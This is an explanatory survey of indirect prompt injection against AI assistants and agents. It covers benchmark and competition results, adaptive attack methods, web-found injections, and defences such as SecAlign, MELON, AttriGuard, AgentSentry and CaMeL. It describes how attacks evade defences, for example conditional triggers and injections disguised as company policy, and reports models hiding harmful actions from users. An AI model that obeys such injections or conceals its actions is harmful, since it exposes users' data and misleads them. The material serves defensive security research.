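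An attack success rate can also be low because the model fails at the attacker's task even when the injection works. In 2024 this happened often with weaker models, so more capable ones tended to be easier to attack. Partial success also counts as failure. For example, no attack got GPT-4o both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal information, although it often did one of the two.

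Small changes in wording could have large effects. An injection that didn't name the user succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of pairs. Adding the user's correct name raised this only to 46.1%, but adding a wrong name cut it to 23.2%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because fixed attack texts no longer worked on the newest models by mid-2025 (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). A near-zero score against fixed texts is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts the text to the defence.

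### When people can adapt their attacks

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant that ran on GPT-4o-mini or on Phi-3, a Microsoft model. Over two phases, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails, containing 208,095 unique texts. To succeed, an email had to reach the model's context, get past any defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Participants knew in general how the defences worked, and after each try they learned which of these steps had succeeded.

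In the first phase, about 180,000 of 371,000 submissions reached the model undetected. Some 7,200 of those made the assistant call its email tool, and about 3,000 did so with every detail correct (0.8% of all submissions). Another 21,400 of the roughly 183,000 detected submissions would have succeeded without the defences. The texts that controlled the model best were often the easiest to detect.

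The 0.8% rate includes every failed attempt, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many teams eventually succeeded. In the task that required stealing a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried got past a text classifier protecting GPT-4o-mini, and 17% got past all the defences combined. Across all tasks, teams that beat the classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The organisers strengthened the defences in the second phase, and no team beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini.

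The collected texts also work on models their writers never targeted. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks on GPT-5 without adapting them, 22.8% succeeded. On earlier agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded.

IPIArena, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, covered more kinds of agents. Its 41 scenarios included assistants with tools, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to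 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have carried them out in about 2% of attempts, four times its published attack success rate.

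The attackers could also read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, whereas a stranger who emails someone else's assistant has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to work.

### Current models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Human attackers seem to be running out of ideas that work. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say attacks reused from IPIArena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

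They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which tried out injections, shared notes and copied from the best attempts so far. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. They tried to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as recording invented blood pressure readings while the user was booking a tutor. For the Gemini models, the researchers turned off every safeguard outside the model.

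Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within 320. Within 320 tries, attacks succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against three leading models with public weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The study didn't include any Claude or GPT models.

In those tests, Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker instead, Argon resisted all 150 tries in every scenario. A model's score can therefore get worse after release, even if the model doesn't change, because attackers get access to a better one.

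The harmless goals make the results harder to apply to theft. A model that will record false blood pressure readings might still refuse to email out a password because it detects the danger. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source, rather than whether it can detect harm. They add that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result.

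They also ran one test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with all the defences of Google's commercial service on. The attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 tries per case. The attacker was weaker and the tasks were different from those in the tests without safeguards, so this result doesn't show how much the safeguards helped.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Defences outside the model | Could attackers adapt? | Success |
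|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | One for each of 629 pairs | None | No | 45.8% of pairs |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 | 370,724 | On | Yes | 0.8% of attempts |
| IPIArena | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 12,000 | None described | Yes | 0.5% of attempts, 35% of scenarios |
| IPIArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 19,600 | None described | Yes | 8.5% of attempts, 100% of scenarios |
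| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 per scenario | Off | Yes | 34% of scenarios |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Up to 25 per case | On | Yes | 7.5% of cases |

Success rates also vary with the kind of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that write compliance documents. The mean attack success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% for GPT-4o. Sonnet's rate was 0% for attempts to override its instructions, 2% for data theft and no more than 5% for two other categories, so some other kind of attack must have worked much more often to raise the mean to 10.7%. On GPT-4o, attempts to make the model falsify content succeeded every time.

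### What repetition adds

An attacker can usually send more than one email. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

and 69 attempts are enough for an even chance. An assistant that reads hundreds of outside messages a week could therefore be at serious risk from an attack that nearly always fails.

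Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose one text in a hundred always works on a model and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success. One who sends 100 different texts has about a 63% chance, and one who has already found the working text by testing on their own account needs to send only one email. Real models fall between this example, where a text always or never works, and full independence. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they came from, at least half worked again.

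Some tasks are also much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario, and at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the scenarios (35%). If every attempt had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, that figure would have been about 80%. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the difference, but Opus probably also resisted certain attacks almost completely.

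Attackers can improve by learning from earlier attempts. In the Gemini 4 Argon test, they broke 13% of scenarios in the first 150 tries and 34% by 320 tries, compared with about 26% if they had kept the same pace. The attacking agents shared what they learned, which may explain the faster pace, but with only 100 scenarios, part of the gap could be chance.

Defenders can learn too, so a company may block a sender after one suspicious email, and a vendor may patch a flaw after the first report. Until then, a text that works on one user's assistant will probably work on many others that run on the same model. In IPIArena, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks are therefore likely to come in bursts, with long quiet periods in which the average success rate looks reassuring.

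### What the benchmarks leave out

More attempts don't make up for a test that leaves out important kinds of attack. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues used their nine dimensions of injection to examine nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and IPIArena. Most of the benchmarks concentrate on one type of attack, in which a single visible, readable text acts without waiting for a condition and doesn't change the assistant's memory. Attacks on memory appear mainly in benchmarks built to test them.

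To see which properties the benchmarks test together, the researchers looked at every pair of dimensions. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair allows four combinations of values, which gives

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

combinations. Nineteen of these appear in none of the nine benchmarks, which is the 13% mentioned earlier. The gaps are mostly among the less common properties. In 36 of the 144 combinations both values are of the less common sort, and 15 of those 36 (42%) are missing. Only four of the other 108 are.

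The 13% is a low estimate of how much goes untested, because Chang, Nikolić and colleagues chose benchmarks that differ from one another and counted a combination as covered if it appeared in any of them. A developer who reports results on only one or two benchmarks will leave far more untested. A large dataset doesn't solve this, since the 208,095 texts in LLMail-Inject cover only four attack scenarios. A company whose assistant keeps long-term memories learns little about its memory from a good AgentDojo score.

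### What people have planted on the web

Text on a web page that tells an AI to ignore its instructions may be a joke, a protest or an attack. Researchers can find such text by searching the web, but to show that it harmed someone, they also need evidence that an assistant read and obeyed it and that a real person lost something as a result.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. About half of the 31,206 matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 15,387 were real instructions to an AI, on 11,722 pages.

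Few of these resemble the thefts from Copilot or ChatGPT. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction to return random numbers. Around 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 81% of the injections on their own sites. Only 2% came from visitors' comments and posts, which an outsider would use to attack through someone else's site.

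About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. This doesn't necessarily mean they are malicious, because a site owner would naturally put a message meant only for machines there too.

The researchers also tested whether models obey these texts when they summarise a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, up to 8% of injections worked on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

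Injections turned up on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl addresses, or about eight in a million. An assistant that opened 1,000 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every four months. If it followed 1% of them, it would do so about once every 34 years.

This estimate is only a baseline for untargeted text. The search could find only injections that use familiar phrases, and would have missed one written as an ordinary business request. Attackers can also target their texts, by choosing pages that a particular assistant is likely to open or by emailing the person they want to rob. No crawl of the public web covers private inboxes and shared files, which are the main ways into a personalised assistant.

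### Attempted attacks and proven harm

The memory poisoning cases that Microsoft and Snyk reported are clearer evidence of intent, because people were trying to influence real assistants. Neither report establishes how many users followed a planted recommendation or lost data.

Vendors and the researchers who disclosed flaws in commercial assistants have mostly said that they know of no victims. Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on the real web but measured how often models followed them in controlled trials, so their study doesn't establish harm either. The lack of known victims doesn't show that harm is rare, because a successful attack can leave very little for a victim to notice.

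A user may not notice that an email has been stolen, because copying it leaves the original in place. The assistant may also finish the user's task correctly without mentioning the theft. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, about a quarter to a half of the harmful actions, depending on the model, left no sign in the reply. Agents usually keep a record of their tool calls, but few users would read it after receiving a good summary. If the attack instead changes a figure in that summary, the user may well mistake it for an ordinary model error.

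Vendors can search their logs, but they have to know what to look for and may have commercial reasons not to publish what they find. Even with complete logs, an investigator would have to connect an ordinary-looking image request to a hidden line in an email that someone may since have deleted.

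## How far can training and filtering stop injections?

A developer can try to stop an injection at several points. Training changes how the model treats instructions it finds in data. Marking changes how outside text appears to the model, and a detector is meant to block hostile text before the model reads it. A behaviour check examines the model's proposed tool call before the software runs it. All of these defences rely at least partly on a model's judgement, so they make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

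### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, a method of training a model to follow the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict. A training example might pair an operator's instruction to keep a password secret with a tool result containing a request for the password, and training would reward the model for keeping it secret.

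StruQ applies a similar idea to a single boundary. It puts the user's instruction and the outside data in separate parts of the input, then fine-tunes the model on examples whose data part contains extra instructions. The correct answer follows only the user's instruction. SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer. For an input $x$, let $y_w$ be a response to the user's instruction and $y_l$ a response to the injected one. Training reduces

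$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model beforehand, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Meta SecAlign applies this method to Llama 3.3 70B.

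These methods do well against fixed attack texts. In tests by He and colleagues, StruQ and SecAlign cut attack success to zero on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. But when there was no attack, the model completed only 18% of user tasks with StruQ and 24% with SecAlign, down from 35% with neither. Meta SecAlign cut attack success from 22.1% to 0.8% in one test and raised task completion from 60% to 78%. He and colleagues attribute most of that gain to fewer malformed tool calls, such as ones with a missing bracket, so it doesn't show that a model can learn to resist injection without getting worse at user tasks.

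A model trained on known attacks may still obey new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point to research on image classifiers, where only a stricter form of adversarial training produced meaningful robustness. It searches for the most damaging attack at every training step:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L(\theta; x, a, y)\Big]$$

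Here $a$ is an attack from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$, and $L$ is the model's loss on the correct answer $y$ when the attack accompanies the input $x$. For images, $\mathcal{A}$ can be all changes too small to notice. For language, it would have to include any text an attacker might write, which is too much to search completely.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting marks outside text, as in the earlier tests on false memories, and uses the system instructions to tell the model to treat that text as data. It needs few resources and no training, but the model can ignore the markers, as it can ignore role tags.

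Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, tested this kind of marking on GPT-4o. Attacks that posed as tool documentation succeeded in 21% of cases with marking, down from 30% without it, but those that posed as urgent instructions succeeded in 49%, up from 33%. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the success rate was 27% with marking and 26% without.

### Detectors and false alarms

Most detectors are small language models fine-tuned to classify a text as harmless or as an injection. DataSentinel instead gives a model the suspicious text and tells it to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an injection in the text. Other detectors, such as InstructDetector, look for signs of an injection in a model's internal activations, which most customers can't access.

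Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's assistants read 10 million messages, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then produces

$$0.99 \times 100 = 99 \text{ hits}, \qquad 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Checking them all would take about 168 hours at one minute each. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000.

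The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does with a flagged message. If it leaves the message out of the assistant's context, the user can still open it, and losing one message in a thousand from summaries may be acceptable. Stopping the whole task is more disruptive, especially for agents that read many texts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per text, an agent that reads 20 texts has about a 2% chance of stopping unnecessarily.

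Real detectors can do much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that one widely used classifier intervened in 61% to 65% of harmless agent tasks. The 99% in the example is also generous, because it holds only if attackers don't change their texts to avoid detection.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who changed their texts. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

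The researchers' automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best texts to write new ones. In one version, a language model proposed the texts and reinforcement learning updated its weights after each round. Another version kept a pool of promising texts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, with up to 800 tries per case. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

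The table shows results for the rewriting attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of its tries worked.

| Defence | Tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed without an attack | Fixed text, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
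| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (behaviour check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted injections best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. On GPT-5 Mini, fixed injection texts never worked, with or without a defence, so a test limited to them would have shown no difference between the defences. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would also raise the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini.

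The trained models did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the rewriting attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case, mostly by imitating the operator's instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer a text's role more from its style than from its tags. DataSentinel had been trained against attacks that adapted during training, but the attackers got past it every time by redefining the user's task instead of replacing it.

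Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, for example a company policy that made the attacker's action a required step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request to the assistant doesn't help much against these, because the attacker's action seems to serve that request. A detector that flagged these notes would also flag many real ones.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the rewriting attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know about MELON. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, it added a condition that kept the payload inactive during summaries, and the success rate rose to 95%. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe this weakness to conditional triggers.

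Human attackers did even better than the rewriting attack. On the 29 combinations of case, model and defence that both tried, the rewriting attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Among the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. The automated attacks had access to a detector's confidence score, and all the attackers could watch the agent's response and try again. Nasr and colleagues designed the test to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. But many successful attacks needed few tries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was between 13 and 46 tries, depending on the defence.

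### AttriGuard: would the assistant do this anyway?

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, is a behaviour check that keeps the user's request and changes the outside text. In the earlier invoice example, the hidden line leads the agent to propose an email that sends the attacker a copy. Before the software sends it, AttriGuard does the following:

1. It has a language model rewrite the outside text to remove its force as an instruction. Structured data becomes ordinary sentences, and commands become reports, such as "the text says that a copy should be sent". At the strongest setting, it also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
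2. It reruns the same agent with the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten text in place of the original.
3. It looks for the proposed tool call in the rerun. If the agent calls the same tool with the same details, the software runs the call. If only the details differ, a separate model judges whether the call still fits the user's request.
4. If the call doesn't reappear or the judge rejects it, AttriGuard blocks it, returns a warning, and lets the agent continue with the user's task.

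He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

The agent proposes the call with probability $p_t(c)$ when it has the real text, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ when the text supplies facts but has no other influence. If rewriting the invoice cut the probability of the email from 60% to 3%, the control effect would be about 3.0. For a call the user had asked for, the probability might fall only from 90% to 85%, an effect of 0.06. Commercial models don't usually provide access to these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks only whether the call reappears in one rerun.

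The software could avoid the rerun by giving the agent only rewritten text, but rewriting can lose details the agent needs, such as an exact amount. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 62% of user tasks when it worked only from rewritten text, compared with 71% under AttriGuard, which lets the agent work from the original.

AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack on four models in AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a typical run took 32 seconds instead of 11, and with Llama 3.3 70B it took 41 seconds instead of 14. The Llama agent also processed about twice as much text. Usefulness generally fell only slightly, but Llama completed about 20% fewer of the long travel-planning tasks, where a harmless difference between the two runs could block a legitimate call.

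AttriGuard isn't meant to stop attacks that only change what the assistant writes, such as a hidden line that makes it put $50 instead of $500 in a summary.

### Testing AttriGuard with an adaptive attack

He and colleagues then adapted the rewriting attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* and told the attacker how AttriGuard worked. Within 200 tries per case, the attack succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (6.6%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 (9.8%) on Llama. Its success rates against the other defences ranged from 25% to 82%. Raising the limit to 500 tries on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard.

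All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker dropped the command and only mentioned that the site had more information. Visiting it then seemed a reasonable part of the user's task, and the call survived the rewriting. Such a visit can leak private data through the web request, as the attack on Claude's web-fetch tool showed.

These figures may be too low. The adapted attack by He and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign in 25% of cases, while the original attack by Nasr and colleagues broke it in 96%, usually in a few dozen tries. The cases differed, but such a large gap suggests that the adapted attack was weaker. He and colleagues also used AttriGuard's strongest rewriting for this test but a milder setting for their main results. Finally, 4 successes in 61 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%.

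Zhang and colleagues tested AttriGuard on other models and found weaker results even with fixed texts. Attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 7.3% of cases, and AttriGuard intervened in 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. Most of these interventions did little damage, since GPT-4o still completed 73% of harmless tasks, compared with 78% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues compared AttriGuard with their own system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

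### AgentSentry: remove the instruction and continue

Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry tries to find and remove the passage that is controlling the agent. It first replaces the user's request with an audit question about whether the outside text is trying to direct the agent and, if so, which words do it. It removes those words and reruns the agent with the real request. If both the proposed call and the action that the audit exposed disappear, AgentSentry treats the call as the attacker's. The agent then continues from the cleaned text. AgentSentry also checks for a gradual shift over three steps, and for whether the agent later proposes a suspicious action from an earlier audit.

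In one test, a user wanted to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained hidden instructions to read the user's unread email and forward it. The agent looked up a contact and created the event, and it still proposed both calls when AgentSentry removed the hidden instructions. It then proposed reading the unread email, but it no longer did so once the hidden instructions were removed. AgentSentry therefore blocked that call, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

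AgentSentry is more useful than a simple block because it lets the agent continue the task. On a set of office tasks under attack, the agent completed 92% of user tasks with AgentSentry, but only 55% when the researchers changed it to stop at every alarm. No attack succeeded with either version.

With AgentSentry, none of the 949 fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded on any of the three models tested. It also intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Harmless tasks took 38 seconds on average, compared with 17 without it, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

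AgentSentry did less well on longer tasks, in which the payload was delayed, passed through memory or arrived in pieces. In these tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 71 against AttriGuard. The researchers also designed 36 attacks to exploit how AgentSentry works. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two still worked with AgentSentry on. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry removes instructions but can't check whether a fact is true. AttriGuard's rewriting also preserves facts, so a false bank account number on an invoice would probably get past both.

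Rerunning an agent at every step takes a lot of computation. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by using the user's request to predict which tools the agent should call and where each detail should come from. Ordinary code approves calls that match the prediction, and a language model examines only the others. Attacks succeeded in 0.3% of AgentDojo cases and 5.9% of cases in AgentLure, a benchmark where the right action depends on what the agent reads. When the model's judgement is uncertain, the user decides. A simulated user did this in the tests, and a real one might approve requests less carefully.

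### Is a defence worth having if it gives no guarantee?

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that testers can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. They also don't consider a defence strictly secure if an attacker can beat it with a day's use of ordinary computing hardware.

Earlier work on image classifiers supports their caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. AttriGuard's developers, He and colleagues, ran the same kind of test, so its low attack success rates could also rise when outsiders attack it. They say that AttriGuard is "not provably robust". Zhang and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 949 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up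 to 0.39%, and that figure applies only to attacks like the ones they tested.

The argument for using such defences anyway is that most security works by making attacks harder. Locks and spam filters are useful even though some people get past them. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they consider detectors a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

Their competition provides some evidence of how many more attempts an attacker needs when a defence is in place. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate per attempt from 11.1% to 0.4%, so an attacker would need about 250 attempts per success instead of nine. But on another task, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the PromptGuard detector (23.8% of attempts) than without it (9.3%). A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference may come from who attempted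 each version or how much they had practised.

A higher cost deters an attacker less if they pay it only once. Suppose someone makes $n$ attempts on their own account to find a text that works, then sends it to $N$ users and succeeds with a share $s$ of them. The search cost per victim is

$$\frac{n}{sN}$$

attempts. With $n = 250$, $N = 10{,}000$ and $s = 50\%$, that is one attempt for every 20 victims. A vendor can raise the cost again by spotting accounts that keep testing injections, or by blocking the text soon after its first use. Against an attacker who wants one particular person's data, a single success may be enough, and blocking the text afterwards doesn't recover what the assistant has sent.

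The value of these defences therefore depends on what a successful attacker gains. A filter that stops 99% of attempts could make it unprofitable to plant product recommendations in assistants' memories, because each success earns little. The same filter would be poor protection for an assistant that can pay large invoices without approval, since one success could repay hundreds of failed attempts.

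## Can an assistant be designed so that a successful injection does little harm?

An assistant can be reasonably safe even if its model sometimes obeys an injection, as long as ordinary software limits the damage by deciding what the model's output may do. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) quotes a description of one such design, which treats models as "fundamentally untrusted components" within a secure framework.

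Anthropic's limit on the addresses that Claude's web-fetch tool may open is a small example of such a design in a real product. Software enforced the limit, so an injection could not persuade the model to ignore it. The theft through an alphabetical directory worked because the limit allowed too much.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send their three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The software can work out from the request alone that it needs to read three emails and then send them to that colleague. If it fixes these two steps before it opens the mailbox, a payload in one of the emails can't add a third step.

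*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to show how an agent can handle text without reading it. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model puts that name in its call to Slack, and the software replaces the name with the emails when it runs the call.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. The paper's design patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for better security. Some later systems let agents depart slightly from a fixed plan. Wen and colleagues describe IPIGuard, which lets an agent add steps that only read data, and DRIFT, which also allows other new tool calls if a validator accepts them.

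### One model plans and another reads

An agent that never reads emails can forward them but can't summarise them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email. Some model has to read that email to find the items.

His solution uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the email. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. It returns the action items to the software, which stores them in a variable and adds them to the list without showing them to the privileged model.

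An instruction in Julia's email to delete the user's mail may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything. It can still return false action items, which the software will add to the list.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the two models with checks on the data that passes between them. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution before this paper.

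*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also labels each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to "send the report to the address in Bob's email". Adapting an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan might look like this:

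```
1  message = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
2  address = ask_reader("Find the address for the report", message, EmailAddress)
3  report  = get_file("Quarterly report")
4  send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

If Bob's email honestly asks for the report to go to Anna, a colleague, the plan runs as follows:

- **Line 1:** The interpreter fetches the email, stores it as `message` and records that it came from the mailbox. The privileged model has already written the plan and doesn't see the email.
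- **Line 2:** The quarantined model reads the email and returns Anna's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address, and records that this one came from the email.
- **Line 3:** The interpreter loads the report and records that only the company's staff may read it.
- **Line 4:** Before sending, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`, a short function that allows or denies the call. In this example, the policy requires every recipient to be someone who may read the attachment. Anna works for the company, so the interpreter sends the report.

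Now suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's account and sent an email with instructions to send the report to an outside address and forward the rest of the mailbox:

- **Line 1:** The interpreter fetches and stores the email as before. The plan doesn't change, because the privileged model never reads the new instructions.
- **Line 2:** The email fools the quarantined model, which returns the attacker's address. It can't forward the mailbox because it has no tools, and it can't pass on the instruction because the interpreter accepts only an address.
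- **Line 3:** The interpreter loads the report with the same restriction to staff.
- **Line 4:** The policy finds that the attacker may not read the report, so the interpreter doesn't send it. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can either block such an action or ask the user to confirm it.

The fixed plan prevents the assistant from forwarding the mailbox, and the policy on line 4 prevents it from sending the report to the attacker. Without that policy, the attacker would receive the report even though the assistant had followed its plan.

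The policy would still let the attacker name another employee who may read the report but wasn't meant to receive it. It would also stop the assistant from sending the report to the company's outside auditor if an honest email named them, because the auditor's address, like the attacker's, is an outside address taken from an email. If the assistant asks the user to decide, the user has to know which address is genuine. A stricter policy could reject any recipient taken from an email, but then the assistant could never complete this request without approval.

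### FIDES: labels for secrecy and trust

CaMeL's privileged model has to write the plan before any tool returns a result, whereas FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent plan as it goes. FIDES relies on information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and enforces rules on where labelled data may go and what it may influence.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a set $R$ of people who may read it. If the agent produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the software gives $z$ these labels:

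$$I_z = \begin{cases} T & \text{if } I_x = I_y = T \\ U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

The software uses these labels to enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send data $d$ to a group of recipients $P$ only if $P \subseteq R_d$, meaning all of them may read it. An injection can still trigger a message under the second rule, but the rule limits who can receive private data that way. A designer can apply either rule or both to a given tool.

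Under these rules, an ordinary agent can't take any consequential action once it has read one outside email, because its whole context then counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides data in variables if reading it would make the context less trusted, and leaves the rest visible. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden data, or open a variable itself and accept the restrictions that follow.

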